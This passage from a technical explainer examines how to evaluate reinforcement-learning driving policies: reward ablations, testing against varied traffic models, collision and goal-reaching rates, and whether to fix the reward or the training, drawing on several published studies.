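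Li, Chang and colleagues conclude that the full reward lets the planner put safety first while driving more smoothly. Their experiment shows that the planner can learn to make progress and drive smoothly while doing only slightly worse on collisions. The combined score doesn't support the claim that the planner puts safety first. It includes progress and comfort, and the planner trained on nearly the same formula, so adding rewards for those two was almost bound to raise it. Every version also had the safety rewards, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed.

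*RAD* (2025) trained a driving policy with and without one safety term in its reward, the penalty for hitting moving objects. The policy learns partly by imitating human drivers and partly by reinforcement learning in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. The collision ratio was 0.089 with all reward terms and 0.238 without the penalty. Imitation alone gave 0.229, so reinforcement learning without the penalty did not reduce collisions.

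Removing a single term can also understate how much the safety terms matter. When the researchers set the collision penalty to zero in *DriveVLM-RL*, their agent still had the lowest rate of extreme collisions among the methods they compared. But its reward still contained the hints, so the result doesn't show that safety terms are unnecessary. To measure the combined effect of the safety incentives, a designer has to remove the penalty, the hints and any loss of future reward after a crash at the same time.

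In a passenger setting, the most useful version of this test is to remove the preference term from the reward and retrain the car. If the car stops tailgating, the preference term was the cause, but the designer still doesn't know whether the reward was badly specified or credit was wrongly assigned.

### Change the other drivers

A policy that trains among copies of itself may depend on how those copies drive. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested for this by changing what controlled the other cars in the 1,000 busy scenes. The self-play policy in the table trained with a simple reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. PDM compares 15 ways of following its lane and can't change lanes.

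| Other cars | Self-play policy: at-fault collisions | Self-play policy: reached goal | PDM: at-fault collisions | PDM: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| Simple car-following model | 4.0% | 80.2% | 1.7% | 24.8% |
| Model that imitates recorded drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% | 1.0% | 31.2% |
| Learned "aggressive" drivers | 3.6% | 79.3% | 3.4% | 21.3% |
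| Learned "cautious" drivers | 5.1% | 69.6% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% | 3.1% | 21.2% |

The self-play policy caused 40 collisions among car-following models and 5 among its own copies, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. The replayed recordings are a harsher test than normal traffic because those cars never react, so some of the 21.2% would have been near misses on a real road. But real drivers are sometimes inattentive too, so a car that relies on others to brake will eventually encounter a driver who fails to brake.

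The researchers tested saved versions of the policy up to 100 billion steps, and more training did not steadily lower its collision rate among car-following models. They also trained a policy with a complex reward that included comfort and lane keeping. It showed the same pattern with an even larger gap, although its collision weight was 3.0 instead of 0.5, because a heavier penalty can't prepare a policy for traffic that was absent from its training.

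The safety of a hurry setting could also depend on other drivers. Following closely or cutting in may be safe among copies of the policy that always make room, so a preference sweep in training traffic could show no trade-off. The tester should repeat the sweep in each kind of traffic. This should include cautious drivers as well as aggressive ones, because the cautious drivers in this benchmark were at least as difficult for both planners.

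### Check how much the car attempted

A car can have few collisions because it avoids every difficult manoeuvre. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, published in October 2026, argues that the share of drives that reach the goal without a collision is more informative than the raw collision rate. In its method, half of the simulated cars earn extra reward for making their neighbours' networks less certain, and the other half learn to drive normally among them.

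| Policy | Goal without collision | Collisions | Left the road | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 99.29% | 1.92% | 0.87% | 0.24% |
| New method | 99.41% | 2.25% | 1.13% | 0.20% |

The table doesn't support the paper's explanation that the extra collisions come from more active driving. Even if all the additional unfinished drives under ordinary self-play had ended in collisions, its collision rate would have risen by only 0.04 points, while the gap between the two policies is 0.33 points. With four training runs per method, that gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so the new policy probably does collide more often.

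The two columns must also have different denominators, because on the nuPlan benchmark the new method's rates of reaching the goal without a collision (99.12%) and of colliding (9.53%) add up to more than 100%. The rates therefore don't show how the extra collisions relate to the extra arrivals.

The general argument is sound, and PDM is a better example of it. Among car-following models, PDM collided less than half as often as the self-play policy but reached its goal in only a quarter of scenes. It caused about 6.9 collisions per 100 arrivals, compared with about 5.0 for the self-play policy.

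Collisions per arrival shouldn't replace the plain collision rate, because the people on the road care about how many crashes happen. A tester should report both, along with speed, distance and the number of risky manoeuvres attempted. Suppose in 100 chances to overtake, one car tries 10 times and crashes once, while another tries 50 times and crashes twice. The first car has fewer crashes but is worse at overtaking. If a hurry setting made the first car try 50 times, it would crash about five times.

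### Decide whether to repair the reward or the training

When these tests reveal a dangerous habit, the designer can compare the car with a safer alternative under the same reward, as described earlier for tailgating. The self-play benchmark contains the numbers needed for this comparison. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also tested a hybrid: PDM drives whenever it finds an acceptable path, and the self-play policy takes over otherwise. When the policy takes over, the hybrid simulates each of its eight most likely actions for one second and picks the best.

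The simple reward gives 1 point for arriving and subtracts 0.5 for leaving the road and 0.5 + 0.1v for a collision at v metres per second. If we assume that collisions happen at 10 m/s and ignore both discounting and collisions that the car didn't cause, the average returns are:

| Other cars | Driver | At-fault collisions | Reached goal | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | Self-play policy | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.96 |
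| | Hybrid | 0.3% | 95.3% | 0.95 |
| Car-following models | Self-play policy | 4.0% | 80.2% | 0.74 |
| | Hybrid | 0.8% | 76.7% | 0.75 |

In its training traffic, the self-play policy earns slightly more reward than the hybrid, so there is no sign that it learned the wrong behavior there. Among car-following models, the hybrid is the safer driver and earns slightly more. The reward therefore favors the safer driver, and the self-play policy does worse because it lacks experience with such traffic. The natural fix is to train it in more varied traffic.

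However, the hybrid earns only 0.01 points more than the self-play policy, despite causing a fifth as many collisions, and it earns less if the collisions happen below about 5.5 m/s. Anyone who thinks that avoiding 32 collisions is clearly worth 35 fewer arrivals would also need to correct the reward specification, because training in new traffic under this reward could produce a policy that still accepts many of those collisions.

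One car can also have different failures at different preference settings. In the tailgating example, with a crash penalty of 3,000 and a risk of 1 in 1,000, crashes subtract 3 points per trip on average, and keeping a safe gap scores 0:

| Preference points per trip | Average return from following closely | Failure if the trained car follows closely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | Attribution |
| 2 | −1 | Attribution |
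| 4 | +1 | Specification |

If the car tailgates only at the setting worth 4 points, the designer should cap the preference below 3 points or raise the penalty above 4,000. Limiting the crash rate at that setting, or putting safety before preference in the ranking, would also address the tailgating, but more training data would not.

If the car also tailgates at 1 or 2 points, where the reward is already right, the designer should stage hard braking more often in training, add a balanced hint for short gaps, or estimate safety separately and check that estimate against the staged crash rate. If the car trains with GRPO, normalising the safety reward separately and giving it enough weight may also help.

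After either repair, the designer has to rerun the whole preference sweep on fresh scenes. Repeatedly fixing faults found in the same 1,000 scenes will produce a car that handles those scenes well but may still tailgate elsewhere.
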